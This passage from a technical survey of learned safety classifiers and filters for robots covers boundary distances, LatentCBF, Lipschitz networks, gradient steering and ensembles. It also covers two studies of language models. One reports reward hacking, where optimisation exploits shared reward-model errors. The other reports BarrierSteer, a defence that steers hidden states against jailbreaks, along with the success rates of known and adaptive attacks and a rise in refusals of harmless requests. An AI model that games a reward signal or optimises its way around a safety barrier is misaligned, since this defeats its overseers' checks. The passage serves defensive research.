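These formulas measure the distance to the learned boundary. Engineers can easily mistake it for the distance to the true failure set, the time left until failure, or the probability of failure. Two cars driving towards a wall illustrate the difference. Car A is 40 metres away at 20 metres per second, and car B is 10 metres away at 2 metres per second. Both can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so car A needs 33.3 metres to stop and car B needs 0.3 metres. Car A's brakes fail completely in 1% of cases, and car B's in 5%. A classifier that receives only distance and speed has perfectly learned the unsafe set for cars with working brakes.

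| Quantity | Car A | Car B | Safer car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the learned boundary, at the same speed | 6.7 m | 9.7 m | B |
| Distance to the failure set (the wall) | 40 m | 10 m | A |
| Time to impact without braking | 2 s | 5 s | B |
| Probability of a crash if the driver brakes now | 1% | 5% | A |

Even the first row depends on a choice of units. Car A would enter the unsafe set if it were 6.7 metres closer to the wall or 1.9 metres per second faster. To calculate a single shortest distance, engineers have to decide how many metres to treat as equal to one metre per second.

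The safety value function gives the worst future margin under the best actions. If the margin is the distance to the wall, the value is also 6.7 metres for car A and 9.7 metres for car B. *When World Models Lie* instead uses a learned classifier's score as the margin, so the value has the same arbitrary scale as that score.

Filters that work from camera images usually measure distance in a latent space. *Latent Barrier Steering* (2026) relates latent distances to physical ones for a planner that decodes each latent point into a path. If the safety margin changes by at most L₁ per metre of movement, and the path moves by at most L₂ metres per latent unit, then the margin changes by at most L₁L₂ per latent unit. For example, if L₁ is 1, L₂ is 4, and the boundary is half a latent unit away, the physical margin is at most 2 metres and could be only a centimetre.

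An encoder can also map different states to the same latent point. Mootz and colleagues describe a correction that subtracts, from a reference state's safety margin, the largest drop in safety between that state and any other with the same latent point. If the reference state is 2 metres from failure and the largest drop is 1.5 metres, only half a metre is certain. Calculating the drop requires the true states, which a robot with cameras does not have. As a simpler measure, Mootz and colleagues group recorded actions with similar latent points and count the safe ones that share a group with a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per group must reject at least those safe actions to stop every recorded hazard.

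Conformal calibration does not supply the missing distance either, because its limit on missed hazards holds even if the scores are unrelated to distance.

### Why ordinary training gives no distance

A robot one centimetre from a spill and a robot a metre away both get the label "safe". The labels do give an upper limit on the distance to the failure set, because the set can't be farther away than the nearest recorded failure. But cross-entropy, the usual loss, doesn't use this limit, and it also favours outputs that change steeply at the boundary.

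Suppose the classifier s(x) = Wx has two training examples, an unsafe one at x = −1 and a safe one at x = 1. For every positive W, the boundary is at 0, one unit from both examples. The average loss is 0.31 for W = 1, 0.007 for W = 5 and 0.00005 for W = 10. Training therefore keeps increasing W, even though the classifier already labels both examples correctly and their distances to the boundary never change.

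Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Pay attention to your loss* that, in general, a network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit and its predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 as its cross-entropy loss approaches zero on a training set with both labels. When they trained a network on handwritten digits, the size of its weights, measured by the spectral norm, grew fivefold over 25 rounds, while its accuracy on new digits stayed at about 99%.

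Bounding the classifier's output can remove the remaining information about distance. The discounted recursion for the safety value function needs a bounded margin function, so engineers often pass the score through tanh, which limits it to between −1 and 1. Like the conversion to probabilities, this makes high scores almost indistinguishable. With a steep boundary, nearly every state gets a margin close to 1 or −1. On the icy path to the cliff, a saturated margin function would give the two safe positions, A and B, a value of 1 instead of 4 and 3, so the margin would no longer show that B is closer to the ice.

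In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, Ravula and Ramesh (2026) replaced a collision classifier with an unbounded barrier function on a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The barrier function's loss penalizes safe states that score below 1 and unsafe states that score above −1, and scores beyond those thresholds don't reduce it further. With one fixed obstacle, the arm reached its target without a collision in 75.6% of 500 trials, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 classifier settings.

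The planner also used one output as a penalty and the other as a constraint on each step, so the shape of the output may not explain the whole gain. With random obstacles, the barrier function succeeded in 33.0% of trials, whereas a classifier-based planner had reached 70.5% under matching conditions. Ravula and Ramesh attribute the drop partly to training data from a planner that ignored obstacles.

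### LatentCBF

Nakamura and colleagues addressed saturation with LatentCBF in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. The method learns a safety value function from camera images and uses it as a barrier function, so the filter can adjust an action slightly instead of switching to the fallback policy.

It rests on a theorem about slopes. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the margin function and D that of the dynamics, so that two states a distance d apart are at most Dd apart after the same action. If the discount factor γ satisfies γD < 1, the Lipschitz constant of the discounted safety value function is at most

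L × max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γD)}

The proof bounds the difference in value between two states one unit apart. The difference is at most L if the present margins determine it, and at most (1 − γ)L + γDK if the next states do, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the value function. Solving K ≤ (1 − γ)L + γDK for K gives the second term.

The theorem assumes that the margin function, the value function and the dynamics all have finite Lipschitz constants. LatentCBF uses a γ of 0.995, so the condition on γ requires D to be below 1.005. With a D of 1, the value function is at most as steep as the margin function. With a D of 1.004 it can be almost five times as steep, and with a D of 1.01 the theorem no longer applies. A robot arm that either just touches a block or just misses it can easily exceed the limit on D. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the conditions in a learned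 latent space, and they use the theorem as motivation. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the value function's steepness, it shows that a smooth margin function is sufficient for a smooth value function but not that it is necessary.

To get a smooth margin function from ordinary safe and failed labels, LatentCBF adds up three losses:

- The first lowers the average score of failed states and raises that of safe ones.
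- The gradient penalty, (‖∇l‖ − β)², keeps the slope of the margin function l close to a target β. Training applies it at random points on straight lines between a safe and a failed latent state.
- The sign loss penalises safe states with negative scores and failed states with positive ones.

The first two come from Wasserstein GANs, in which an image generator learns by competing with a second network, the critic, that learns to score real images higher than generated ones. Limiting the critic's slope makes differences between its scores reflect geometric distance rather than an arbitrary scale (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, 2026). LatentCBF needs no generator because the recordings already contain both groups.

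The sign loss is necessary because adding a constant to every score leaves the other two losses unchanged, so they do not determine where the boundary lies. Choosing the best constant after training would not always help. Béthune and colleagues prove that for some pairs of groups that don't overlap, a classifier trained only to separate the average scores under a slope limit is wrong almost half the time.

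Dividing a score by the target slope β gives an estimated distance to the boundary in latent units. The target slope was 0.1 in simulation and 0.02 on the robot, so a score of 0.05 in simulation would put the boundary about half a unit away. The true distance could be smaller, because the penalty only discourages other slopes and applies only along the sampled lines.

LatentCBF also changes the value function's training data. Reinforcement learning normally tries only the fallback policy's actions. In the task with the open bag of Skittles, the fallback policy may never grasp the bag, so the value function learns little about what happens when the robot lifts it. LatentCBF therefore follows the nominal policy in half of the imagined runs. In those runs, it computes the training target as if the nominal policy also chose the next action. This can make the value too low if the fallback policy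 could still have prevented a failure.

In simulation, a car had to drive between two circular obstacles using camera images. The gradient penalty cut the largest step-to-step change in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17 without making the classification less accurate. Nakamura and colleagues then compared filters over 100 drives each. The correction in the table is the average change to the turn rate when the filter intervened. The turn rate could range from −2 to 2.

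| Filter | Margin function | Average correction | Drives without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41% |
| Switches to the fallback policy | ordinary classifier | 1.5 | 97% |
| Switches to the fallback policy | gradient penalty | 2.0 | 100% |
| Barrier condition | ordinary classifier | 1.3 | 97% |
| Barrier condition | gradient penalty | 1.1 | 100% |

The paper highlights that the barrier condition reduced the correction by 45% with the gradient penalty but only by 13% without it. Part of this contrast arises because the penalty made the switching filter's corrections larger. The difference between the two barrier filters' average corrections, 1.1 with the penalty and 1.3 without, is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.0). Changing α, the share of its safety value that the system must keep at each step, gives clearer evidence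 of saturation. This setting should control how early the filter intervenes. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.7 raised the average correction from 1.1 to 1.3 with the penalty but had no visible effect on the saturated version without the penalty, where the average stayed at 1.3.

The nominal policy for the real robot arm had learned from both safe and unsafe ways of grasping the Skittles bag. Nakamura and colleagues chose three starting positions. The policy always spilled Skittles from one, never from another, and usually from the third. They ran each filter 20 times from each position, and the table shows how often the robot lifted the bag without spilling.

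| Filter | Always spilled | Never spilled | Usually spilled | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% |
| Switching, with gradient penalty | 10% | 100% | 5% | 38% |
| Barrier condition, no gradient penalty | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so the rise in success from 38% to 80% is a gain in usefulness, not safety. The other two filters mostly stopped the robot without letting it lift the bag. Removing either the barrier condition or the gradient penalty from LatentCBF brought success back to 38%. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lifting motion, a version that had not learned from nominal actions spilled in 20% of trials. The overall success rate depends on the choice of starting positions, and most of the gain came from the position where the nominal policy always failed. In the mixed case,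 LatentCBF still stalled in 60% of runs, partly because its corrections led to states unlike those the nominal policy was trained on.

These experiments show that a smoother margin function makes a better filter, but they do not test whether the margin grows in proportion to the distance from failure. The simulation would have allowed this test because the positions of both obstacles were known.

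### Networks trained as distance functions

A signed distance function gives the distance to the boundary between safe and unsafe states, positive on the safe side and negative on the unsafe side. *The Signed Distance Function* (Boczko and Young, 2018) proposed learning this function for classification instead of one that only indicates the class. On linear test problems, the method made on average half as many errors as standard support vector machine classifiers.

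*The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that the slope of a signed distance function never exceeds 1. Many current methods therefore use networks whose slope cannot exceed 1. One way to enforce this limit is to divide each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. The score is then a guaranteed lower bound on the distance to the learned boundary.

Limiting the slope doesn't restrict which boundaries a network can learn, because dividing any classifier's score by its Lipschitz constant gives a slope of at most 1 and leaves every verdict unchanged. Béthune and colleagues showed this flexibility by training a slope-limited network on randomly labeled images until it reproduced 99.96% of the labels.

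But a slope limit alone does not produce a useful distance, because the score may still be almost flat. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) used binary labels to train a classifier to recognise when a robot arm was about to fail at a task, with an architecture that limited the slope to 2.5. The classifier separated safe from unsafe cases almost perfectly (AUROC 0.987), yet 97.4% of its gradients in the unsafe region were below 0.01. At those points, the distance estimated from the gradient is more than 250 times the guaranteed minimum, so the two together barely narrow down the distance.

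Training therefore also has to push the slope up towards its limit. A loss called hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein does this. With y = 1 for safe and −1 for unsafe examples, it is

−y s(x) + c × max(0, m − y s(x))

where c and m are constants. The first term rewards ever larger scores on the correct side. Because the network can't become steeper than 1, the best it can do is to rise at nearly that rate, as a distance does. The second term penalises examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or within m of it. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) uses this loss to learn the shapes of objects from points labelled as inside or outside. By construction, the resulting function can't overestimate the distance, even during training.

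The loss still needs examples of both classes, and failures are often scarce. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) generates examples of the missing class by moving random points towards the normal data. The slope limit ensures that the points do not overshoot the boundary. If the normal data are recordings of safe driving, the learned function measures distance to familiar states, which can be large even for a harmless state.

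When a simulator can supply true distances, engineers can train a network on them directly. Béthune and colleagues trained one on the true distances for 160,000 points around a snowflake-shaped boundary with very sharp corners, and the network reproduced the boundary closely.

For camera images, the guarantee usually applies to the encoder's output, not to the image itself. Attention layers, the main component of transformer networks, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of older image networks. LatentCBF's robot experiment uses a transformer encoder, so limiting the slope of the margin function bounds how far the latent state can move before the verdict changes, but not how much the image can change.

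### Comparing distances across an ensemble

With an ensemble, engineers can compare several estimates of the same distance. They first have to put the scores on a common scale, since members with different slopes give different scores at the same distance. Suppose five members judge one state, and each has a constant slope:

| Member | Score | Slope | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
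| 2 | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Members 1 and 2 return the same score, but their estimated distances to the boundary are very different. The distance estimates from members 1, 3 and 4 agree, even though members 3 and 4 return very different scores. The standard deviation of the scores, 1.7, mostly reflects differences in slope, so it doesn't show that member 2's distance estimate is the only outlier.

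The distances have a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A cautious estimate could subtract two standard deviations from the mean or use the smallest distance, both of which give 0.5 here. If the distances are guaranteed minimums, all five members will still call the state safe after any change smaller than 0.5 units, and at least four will after any change smaller than 2 units, so the majority vote will not change within that range.

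Dividing a member's score by its gradient at the state fails where the score has levelled off, as in the tanh example, and one saturated member can then dominate the mean. Dividing by an upper limit on the slope avoids this, but a member whose limit is higher than necessary will underestimate the distance to the unsafe set. The bounds therefore differ partly because some are looser than others. Giving all members the same slope limit and a loss that pushes them towards it makes their scores more comparable. In a simulator, engineers can also check each member's scores against true distances and rescale them.

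The distances must also be measured in the same space. If each member has its own encoder, one latent unit can correspond to a centimetre of movement for one member and a metre for another. Members that share an encoder avoid this problem, but they all lack whatever information the encoder leaves out. Alternatively, engineers can measure every member's distance in physical units, for example by finding how far the gripper would have to move before that member's classification changes.

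## Steering by the classifier's gradient

The length of a classifier's gradient helps convert a score into a distance. Its direction shows which small change to the input raises the safety score fastest, so engineers can use it to improve an unsafe action instead of only blocking it.

Take a car that can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and use its spare stopping distance as the safety score, s = d − v²/12. The gradient has one entry for the distance d and one for the speed v:

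∇s = (1, −v/6)

At 12 metres per second, the gradient is (1, −2). An extra metre of distance raises the score by 1, and driving one metre per second slower raises it by about 2. The car can't jump backwards, so a planner needs the gradient with respect to the action. It can get this from a classifier that takes the action as an input, or by combining the state's gradient with a model of the dynamics. For each metre per second squared of deceleration, braking for a tenth of a second lowers the speed by 0.1 metres per second, which raises the score by about 0.2. The gradient's direction also depends on the units. With speed in kilometres per hour, the gradient at the same state is (1, −0.56), which gives speed much less weight.

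Engineers use the gradient in the loss of a planner or policy, in a correction after each step, and in the sampling process of a diffusion policy.

### A penalty in the loss

A planner that improves a plan by small steps can include the classifier in the quantity it minimises. For a simulated arm with seven joints, the baseline planner of Ravula and Ramesh adds the squared distance between gripper and target, a term that favours familiar poses, and a collision penalty. With p for the predicted probability of safety and λ for a fixed weight, the penalty is −λ log p, and it pulls the plan towards safety with a force of

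λ(1 − p)∇s

At a score of 4, 1 − p is 0.02, so the obstacle has almost no influence. At −4, 1 − p is 0.98, but by then the arm is in a predicted collision. Ravula and Ramesh make the transition more gradual by dividing the score by 3 before converting it to a probability.

The penalty also competes with the pull toward the target, and the arm stops short where the two forces cancel. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the arm reached the target in 91.0% of trials but avoided collisions in only 60.4%. Raising the weight to 5 increased the collision-avoidance rate to 68.2% but reduced the rate of reaching the target to 79.4%.

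A penalty in a policy's loss trains the policy itself to propose fewer unsafe actions. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains an ensemble to predict the harm that follows an action, and evaluates the policy by the mean prediction plus k standard deviations. This makes the policy safer but leaves fewer policies to choose from.

In *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) reward a robot arm for changing its path in the direction of the gradient of a distance field, which they compute from the obstacles' geometry rather than with a learned classifier. A second reward term penalises coming close to an obstacle. In 100 simulated runs per task, the arm pushed a moving cube successfully 89% of the time and collided 5% of the time, compared with 79% and 12% without either term. When the task was to remove a bar from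 a conveyor belt, it succeeded 98% of the time and collided 1% of the time, compared with 90% and 7% without either term. Because they removed both terms together, these results don't isolate the effect of the gradient.

Where the penalty enters training also matters. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) compared two places to apply it for a policy that learns from weighted candidate actions. Applying the penalty directly to the weights made the reward collapse, permanently on one task. Subtracting the penalty from the reward kept training stable.

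### A correction after the task step

A planner can handle progress and safety separately instead of balancing them against each other. It first chooses a step towards the goal as if there were no hazard, then applies a separate rule that corrects the step if it reduces safety too much. The barrier condition is one such rule, which limits the fraction by which a single step may reduce the barrier function B.

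Suppose the proposed step ends at a point z where B is below the required target. A small further move δ changes B by about ∇B·δ. For a given length of δ, the gain is largest if δ points along the gradient, so the shortest sufficient move has the form κ∇B. To first order,

B(z + κ∇B) ≈ B(z) + κ‖∇B‖²

Setting the right-hand side equal to the target gives

κ = (target − B) / ‖∇B‖²

For example, suppose B was 1.0 before the step and may fall by at most a fifth, so the target is 0.8. The proposed step gives a B of 0.5, which is 0.3 below the target, and the gradient there has length 2. Then κ = 0.3/2² = 0.075, and the correction moves the point by 0.075 × 2 = 0.15. At a slope of 2, this raises B by 0.3, back to the target.

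The formula fails where B is nearly flat. With a gradient of length 0.1, κ would be 30 and the move would be 3 units long, probably far beyond the range where the approximation holds. Ravula and Ramesh cap κ at 1, which shortens the move to 0.1 units but recovers only 0.01 of the missing 0.3.

Ahmed and Begum met this problem with their monitor for robots that imitate demonstrations. The monitor corrects an unsafe action in fixed-length steps along the gradient. With an ordinary classifier, whose gradients were mostly close to zero, only 6.9% of the corrected actions were safe according to a reference safety function. They then trained a score that peaks at the demonstrated action and declines steadily around it, and the share rose to 100%. In a separate test from 200 unsafe states, limiting the slope alone raised the recovery rate only from 20% to 35%. Adding the peak raised it to 100%,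 with an average of two steps. A correction therefore needs a gradient that is large enough as well as smooth. However, the peak can give a low score to a safe action that no demonstrator used.

Ravula and Ramesh tested the barrier correction on their simulated arm. A network compresses the arm's pose into a latent point of seven numbers. The planner moves this point in up to 300 steps and decodes each position into a pose. A plan succeeds if the gripper ends within 10 millimetres of the target and an exact geometric check finds no collision. The table shows the results for different limits on the share of B that one step may lose, with 500 trials per setting.

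| Allowed loss per step | Fixed obstacle: reached target | Fixed obstacle: no collision | Fixed obstacle: success | Four obstacle positions: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.4% | 88.2% | 46.8% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 86.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
| 10% | 88.2% | 85.0% | 74.4% | 83.8% |
| 20% | 91.4% | 82.0% | 75.6% | 81.6% |
| 30% | 92.2% | 75.8% | 71.0% | 79.6% |
| 100% | 99.0% | 58.4% | 58.0% | 56.6% |

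With the fixed obstacle, the best setting beat the best classifier penalty by 12.0 percentage points. The gain is too large to be due to chance, and every allowed loss from 5% to 30% beat the classifier. Planning took about as long with either method. No test applied the correction to the classifier's score, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the correction.

When the learned score B was not allowed to fall at all, the correction acted in 91% of steps and nearly froze the arm. Yet 12% of the plans collided, so keeping the score from falling doesn't guarantee a safe path, since the score can be wrong and each correction is only approximate. At the other extreme, where B only had to stay at or above zero, the planner took long steps for which the approximation failed, and 42% of the plans collided.

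Training on four obstacle positions raised the best success rate to 83.8%. Ravula and Ramesh suggest that the variety led the network to learn a smoother barrier. But the best success rate fell to 33.0% with random obstacles, which also varied in height and radius.

Ravula and Ramesh give two causes. The barrier now had eleven inputs, and 15,000 planning runs were too few to learn its shape. The training runs also came from a planner that ignored obstacles, and the corrected planner visits different states. Before correction, B averaged −0.28, so the arm was often well inside the region the barrier marks as unsafe, where the condition is easy to meet. With an allowed loss of 5%, B only has to rise from −0.28 to −0.266. The mismatch between the planners can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of planner also supplied the training runs for the two barriers that worked. Ravula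 and Ramesh propose collecting new runs with the corrected planner and training on those.

### Guidance while a diffusion policy samples

A diffusion policy generates a short sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. It learns from demonstrations, so the result resembles what a demonstrator might have done. To make the result safe as well, engineers can use Bayes' rule, which makes the probability of a sequence τ, given that it is safe, proportional to p(τ) × p(safe|τ). Taking logarithms and gradients turns the product into a sum:

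∇log p(τ|safe) = ∇log p(τ) + ∇log p(safe|τ)

The policy already supplies the first term, and a classifier supplies the second. *D-SafeMPC* (2026) uses this split to separate the learned denoising from the safety guidance. Engineers can therefore add a classifier without retraining the policy. For a classifier with safety score s, the second term equals (1 − p)∇s, so it shrinks at high scores, as the penalty in a planner does.

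In *PPGuide*, Wang, Jha and colleagues (2026) guide robot arms with a classifier trained only on whether each run succeeded. A first network learns which moments of a run best predict its outcome. A second network learns from those moments to sort actions into ones that matter for success, ones that matter for failure, and the rest. During sampling, the second network's gradients push actions towards the success group and, much more strongly, away from the failure group. Wang and colleagues explain the difference by saying that failures can happen at many points, whereas an action such as the final grasp helps only at one moment.

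They tested two versions of the policy on each of eight simulated tasks. Guidance raised the success rate in 14 of the 16 cases and lowered it in one, with an average gain of 5 percentage points. They picked the settings that gave the best results, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. Stronger guidance helped up to a point and then made the actions worse and the sampling unstable.

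*PC-Diffuser* (2026) warns that hand-made classifiers often provide no useful gradient and can disrupt the driving behaviour that a diffusion planner has learned. Some methods use the barrier condition instead. One is SafeDiffuser, which *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes as restricting the denoising so that the final sequence lies in a safe set. PC-Diffuser applies the condition to the successive states of the planned drive rather than to the successive denoising steps, because the drive itself must be safe.

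### The gradient of an ensemble

With an ensemble, the gradient depends on how engineers combine the members' scores sᵢ. The gradient of the mean score s̄ is the mean of the members' gradients. The gradient of the lowest score is the gradient of the member with that score, so it can jump when a different member's score becomes the lowest.

For the mean minus k standard deviations, start from the variance of the M scores:

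σ² = (1/M) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²

Differentiating both sides gives

2σ∇σ = (2/M) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(∇sᵢ − ∇s̄)

The deviations sᵢ − s̄ add up to zero, so the term with ∇s̄ drops out:

∇σ = (1/(Mσ)) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)∇sᵢ

Subtracting k∇σ from the gradient of the mean gives

∇(s̄ − kσ) = (1/M) Σ [1 − k(sᵢ − s̄)/σ] ∇sᵢ

The bracketed term is each member's weight, which is above 1 for pessimistic members and below 1 for optimistic ones. A member that is more than σ/k above the mean gets a negative weight, so the correction tends to lower its score. If all members agree exactly, σ is zero and the formula is undefined, so engineers add a small constant to σ.

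Suppose a warehouse robot is x metres from a ledge and y metres into a wet area that the training data don't cover. All three members of the ensemble have learned that the ledge is dangerous, but they extrapolate differently to the wet floor. Their scores are x − y, x and x + y. At x = 2 and y = 1, they return 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.82.

| Rule | Score | Gradient (x, y) | Direction |
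|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | (1, 0) | away from the ledge |
| Worst member | 1 | (1, −1) | away from the ledge and the wet floor |
| Mean minus 2σ | 0.37 | (1, −1.63) | the same, with more weight on leaving the wet floor |

The mean does not steer the robot off the wet floor, because the members' predictions about it cancel out. Subtracting the standard deviation steers the robot both away from the ledge and back towards the familiar dry floor. On the dry floor the members agree, so only the ledge affects the steering.

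Cancellation is more serious when all members classify an action as unsafe but their gradients point in opposing directions. In the steering example, member A scores a command u at −1 − u, so its gradient points left, while member B scores it at u − 1, so its gradient points right. Their mean is −1 for every u, so its gradient is zero. The lowest score, −1 − |u|, and the mean minus k standard deviations, −1 − k|u|, both peak at u = 0. The two cautious rules would therefore steer the car straight at the obstacle. To get past it, the planner has to choose a side, for instance by following a single member's gradient.

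*Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kolli, 2023) describes both problems for ensembles that guide the design of molecules and robots. The mean gradient can stall or oscillate when members conflict, and the gradient of the lowest score often fails to settle. One alternative Kolli tested chooses the direction that most improves the score of the member it helps least. For the two steering members, no direction improves both scores, so the method stops, which at least reveals the conflict. On the wet floor, it gives (1, 0), as the mean does. Its steps improve every member's score but don't move towards states where the members agree.

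### How optimisation exploits a classifier's errors

A planner that searches for high safety scores finds both safe actions and actions that the classifier overrates. Suppose it chooses among 100 actions that all have a true score of 0, and the classifier's errors are independent across actions and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 on average, so the chosen action will look clearly safe. Averaging five ensemble members with independent errors reduces this figure to 1.1. If all members share half of the error variance, averaging five reduces it only to 1.9, and adding more members cannot bring it below about 1.8.

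Following a gradient makes the problem worse because the planner can move in any direction that raises the score, including directions unrelated to safety, rather than finding overrated actions only by chance. Using the lowest score in the ensemble helps, since an action then looks safe only if every member rates it as safe. For this reason, Kwon and colleagues use the most pessimistic of four predictors of harm, though they call this a heuristic.

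The most direct evidence on ensembles comes from language models trained to maximise the score of a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five networks from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. When the researchers selected answers that one reward model scored highly, reward models that shared its pretraining also overrated them, but those pretrained from a different seed rated them much lower.

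Ensembles reduced this exploitation, especially when their members had different pretraining, but did not stop it. Summaries optimised for factual accuracy became too short, and those optimised for quality became too long, because all members made the same kind of error.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports more encouraging results, with performance staying close to its best level however long the optimisation continued. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this work used synthetic preference labels instead of human ones. The experiment also deliberately made 25% of the labels noisy, and errors from random noise are probably easier to average out than a bias that all members learn from the same data.

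*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) supports both findings with a proof. Optimising a large enough ensemble gives the same result as optimising the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but the exploitation persists if the members share an error. The damage can grow exponentially with the size of the error, and also as training lets the model move further from its starting point. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged another model's answers to school maths problems. The judges' scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as had happened with a single judge.

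The same problem arises whenever a planner optimises against safety classifiers. Engineers can check for it by scoring the steered actions with a separate classifier that wasn't used for steering, much as Eisenstein and colleagues did with reward models. The check works only if that classifier doesn't share the others' errors. Small corrections are also safer, because the scores are most reliable near the training data.

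### BarrierSteer

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of correction to stop language models from producing harmful text. BarrierSteer corrects the hidden state, a list of numbers that the model computes for each token, or piece of a word, as it generates text. It doesn't change the model's weights.

For training, they collected responses to requests for 320 kinds of harmful behaviour, disguised with nine known attack methods. An existing classifier labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and every token received its response's label, so a harmless opening sentence counts as unsafe if the response later turns harmful. This corresponds to the label "eventual failure under this policy" for a car. The process gave about 2.75 million labelled hidden states per model.

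Four small networks learn from these states. All four must give a safe state a positive score, but an unsafe state needs a negative score from only one of them. The networks can therefore specialise, and their disagreement doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty as it would in an ensemble of independent members. BarrierSteer combines their scores bₖ into a smooth version of the minimum:

B = −(1/c) ln Σ e^(−c bₖ)

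B never exceeds the lowest score, and with c = 100 and four networks, B is at most 0.014 below that score. B's gradient shifts gradually from one network's gradient to another's.

If B is negative at the current token, BarrierSteer corrects the change v in the hidden state since the previous token. It looks for the change u closest to v for which ∇B·u is at least −rB, where r sets the strength. The solution is u = v + κ∇B, with

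κ = max{0, (−rB − ∇B·v) / ‖∇B‖²}

Suppose B is −0.5, the gradient has length 2, and the last change lowered the score by 1, so ∇B·v = −1. At a strength of 0.01, κ is 1.005/4 = 0.251. Almost all of this correction cancels the drop, and the rest pushes the state towards safety. At a strength of 1, κ is 0.375.

Tran and colleagues tested four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 80 new kinds of harmful behaviour. The adaptive attack, which they kept out of training, optimises its prompts against the defended model. Each cell shows the rate without BarrierSteer, then with it at a strength of 0.01.

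| Model | Success of nine known attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Harmless requests refused | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

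BarrierSteer stopped nearly all of the known attacks, but the same attack methods had produced its training data. The adaptive attack is a better test of whether an optimiser can get around the barrier, and on Gemma it still succeeded more than half the time. This success rate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across training runs. The classifier that labelled the training data also scored the results, so any harmful text it overlooks would be missed in both.

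The paper's conclusion that BarrierSteer preserves the models' usefulness holds for general knowledge, where no score fell by more than 1.7 percentage points, but Qwen solved only about half as many maths problems as before. The strength of the correction may not be the cause of this drop, since Qwen's maths score was just as low at a tenth of the strength, and three other steering methods lowered it by a similar amount.

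On Qwen, raising the strength from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%. But the model then refused 77% of harmless requests, and its general knowledge score fell from 56% to 38%. The correction took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 140 to 191 for an earlier method that searches for a safe hidden state by gradient descent.

Tran and colleagues also trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud and hate speech. On a test covering all 14 kinds, 22.8% of Qwen's responses were harmful without steering. A single barrier, trained for only one kind of harm, still reduced this to 4.7% on average, and combining all 14 with the smooth minimum reduced it to 0.9%. With linear classifiers in place of the neural networks, the rate for all 14 combined was 2.9%.

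## Learning by trial with an uncertain safety estimate

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from recordings that already contained failures. An agent that learns by trial collects its own data, so it must encounter some danger to learn what is dangerous. Early in training, its safety estimates rest on few examples, and its untrained policy keeps leading it into unfamiliar states. *SHAPO* (2026) proposes a safer way to update policies, since the agent cannot avoid these states and the predictions of its policy and value function are unreliable there.

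An ensemble doesn't remove the need for this experience, but its disagreement can indicate where the agent should be careful.

### Going slowly where the ensemble disagrees

In 2017, Kahn and colleagues proposed that a robot make its early mistakes at low speed. A gentle collision provides a training example and does little damage.

The collision predictor is a neural network with two layers of 40 units. It takes a camera image and the controls planned for the next few time steps, and predicts whether the robot will collide during those steps. It is trained on short sequences from the robot's own runs, each labelled by whether a collision occurred.

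Kahn and colleagues estimated uncertainty by combining dropout with an ensemble of networks, each trained on its own random resample of the data. Dropout switches off random units in each network during both training and use, so every pass through the same network gives a slightly different score. The simulations used 50 networks, but the real robots could run only five in the time available, which is often too few for an accurate estimate. Dropout adds variety with little extra computation, though on its own it underestimates the uncertainty.

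The planner uses the cautious estimate described earlier, which subtracts λ standard deviations from the mean safety score. With q for the resulting collision probability, v for the speed and c for a fixed weight, it minimises

task cost + q × c × v²

Suppose the task cost is (v − v₀)², where v₀ is the target speed, and q is the same at every speed. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best speed:

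v = v₀ / (1 + cq)

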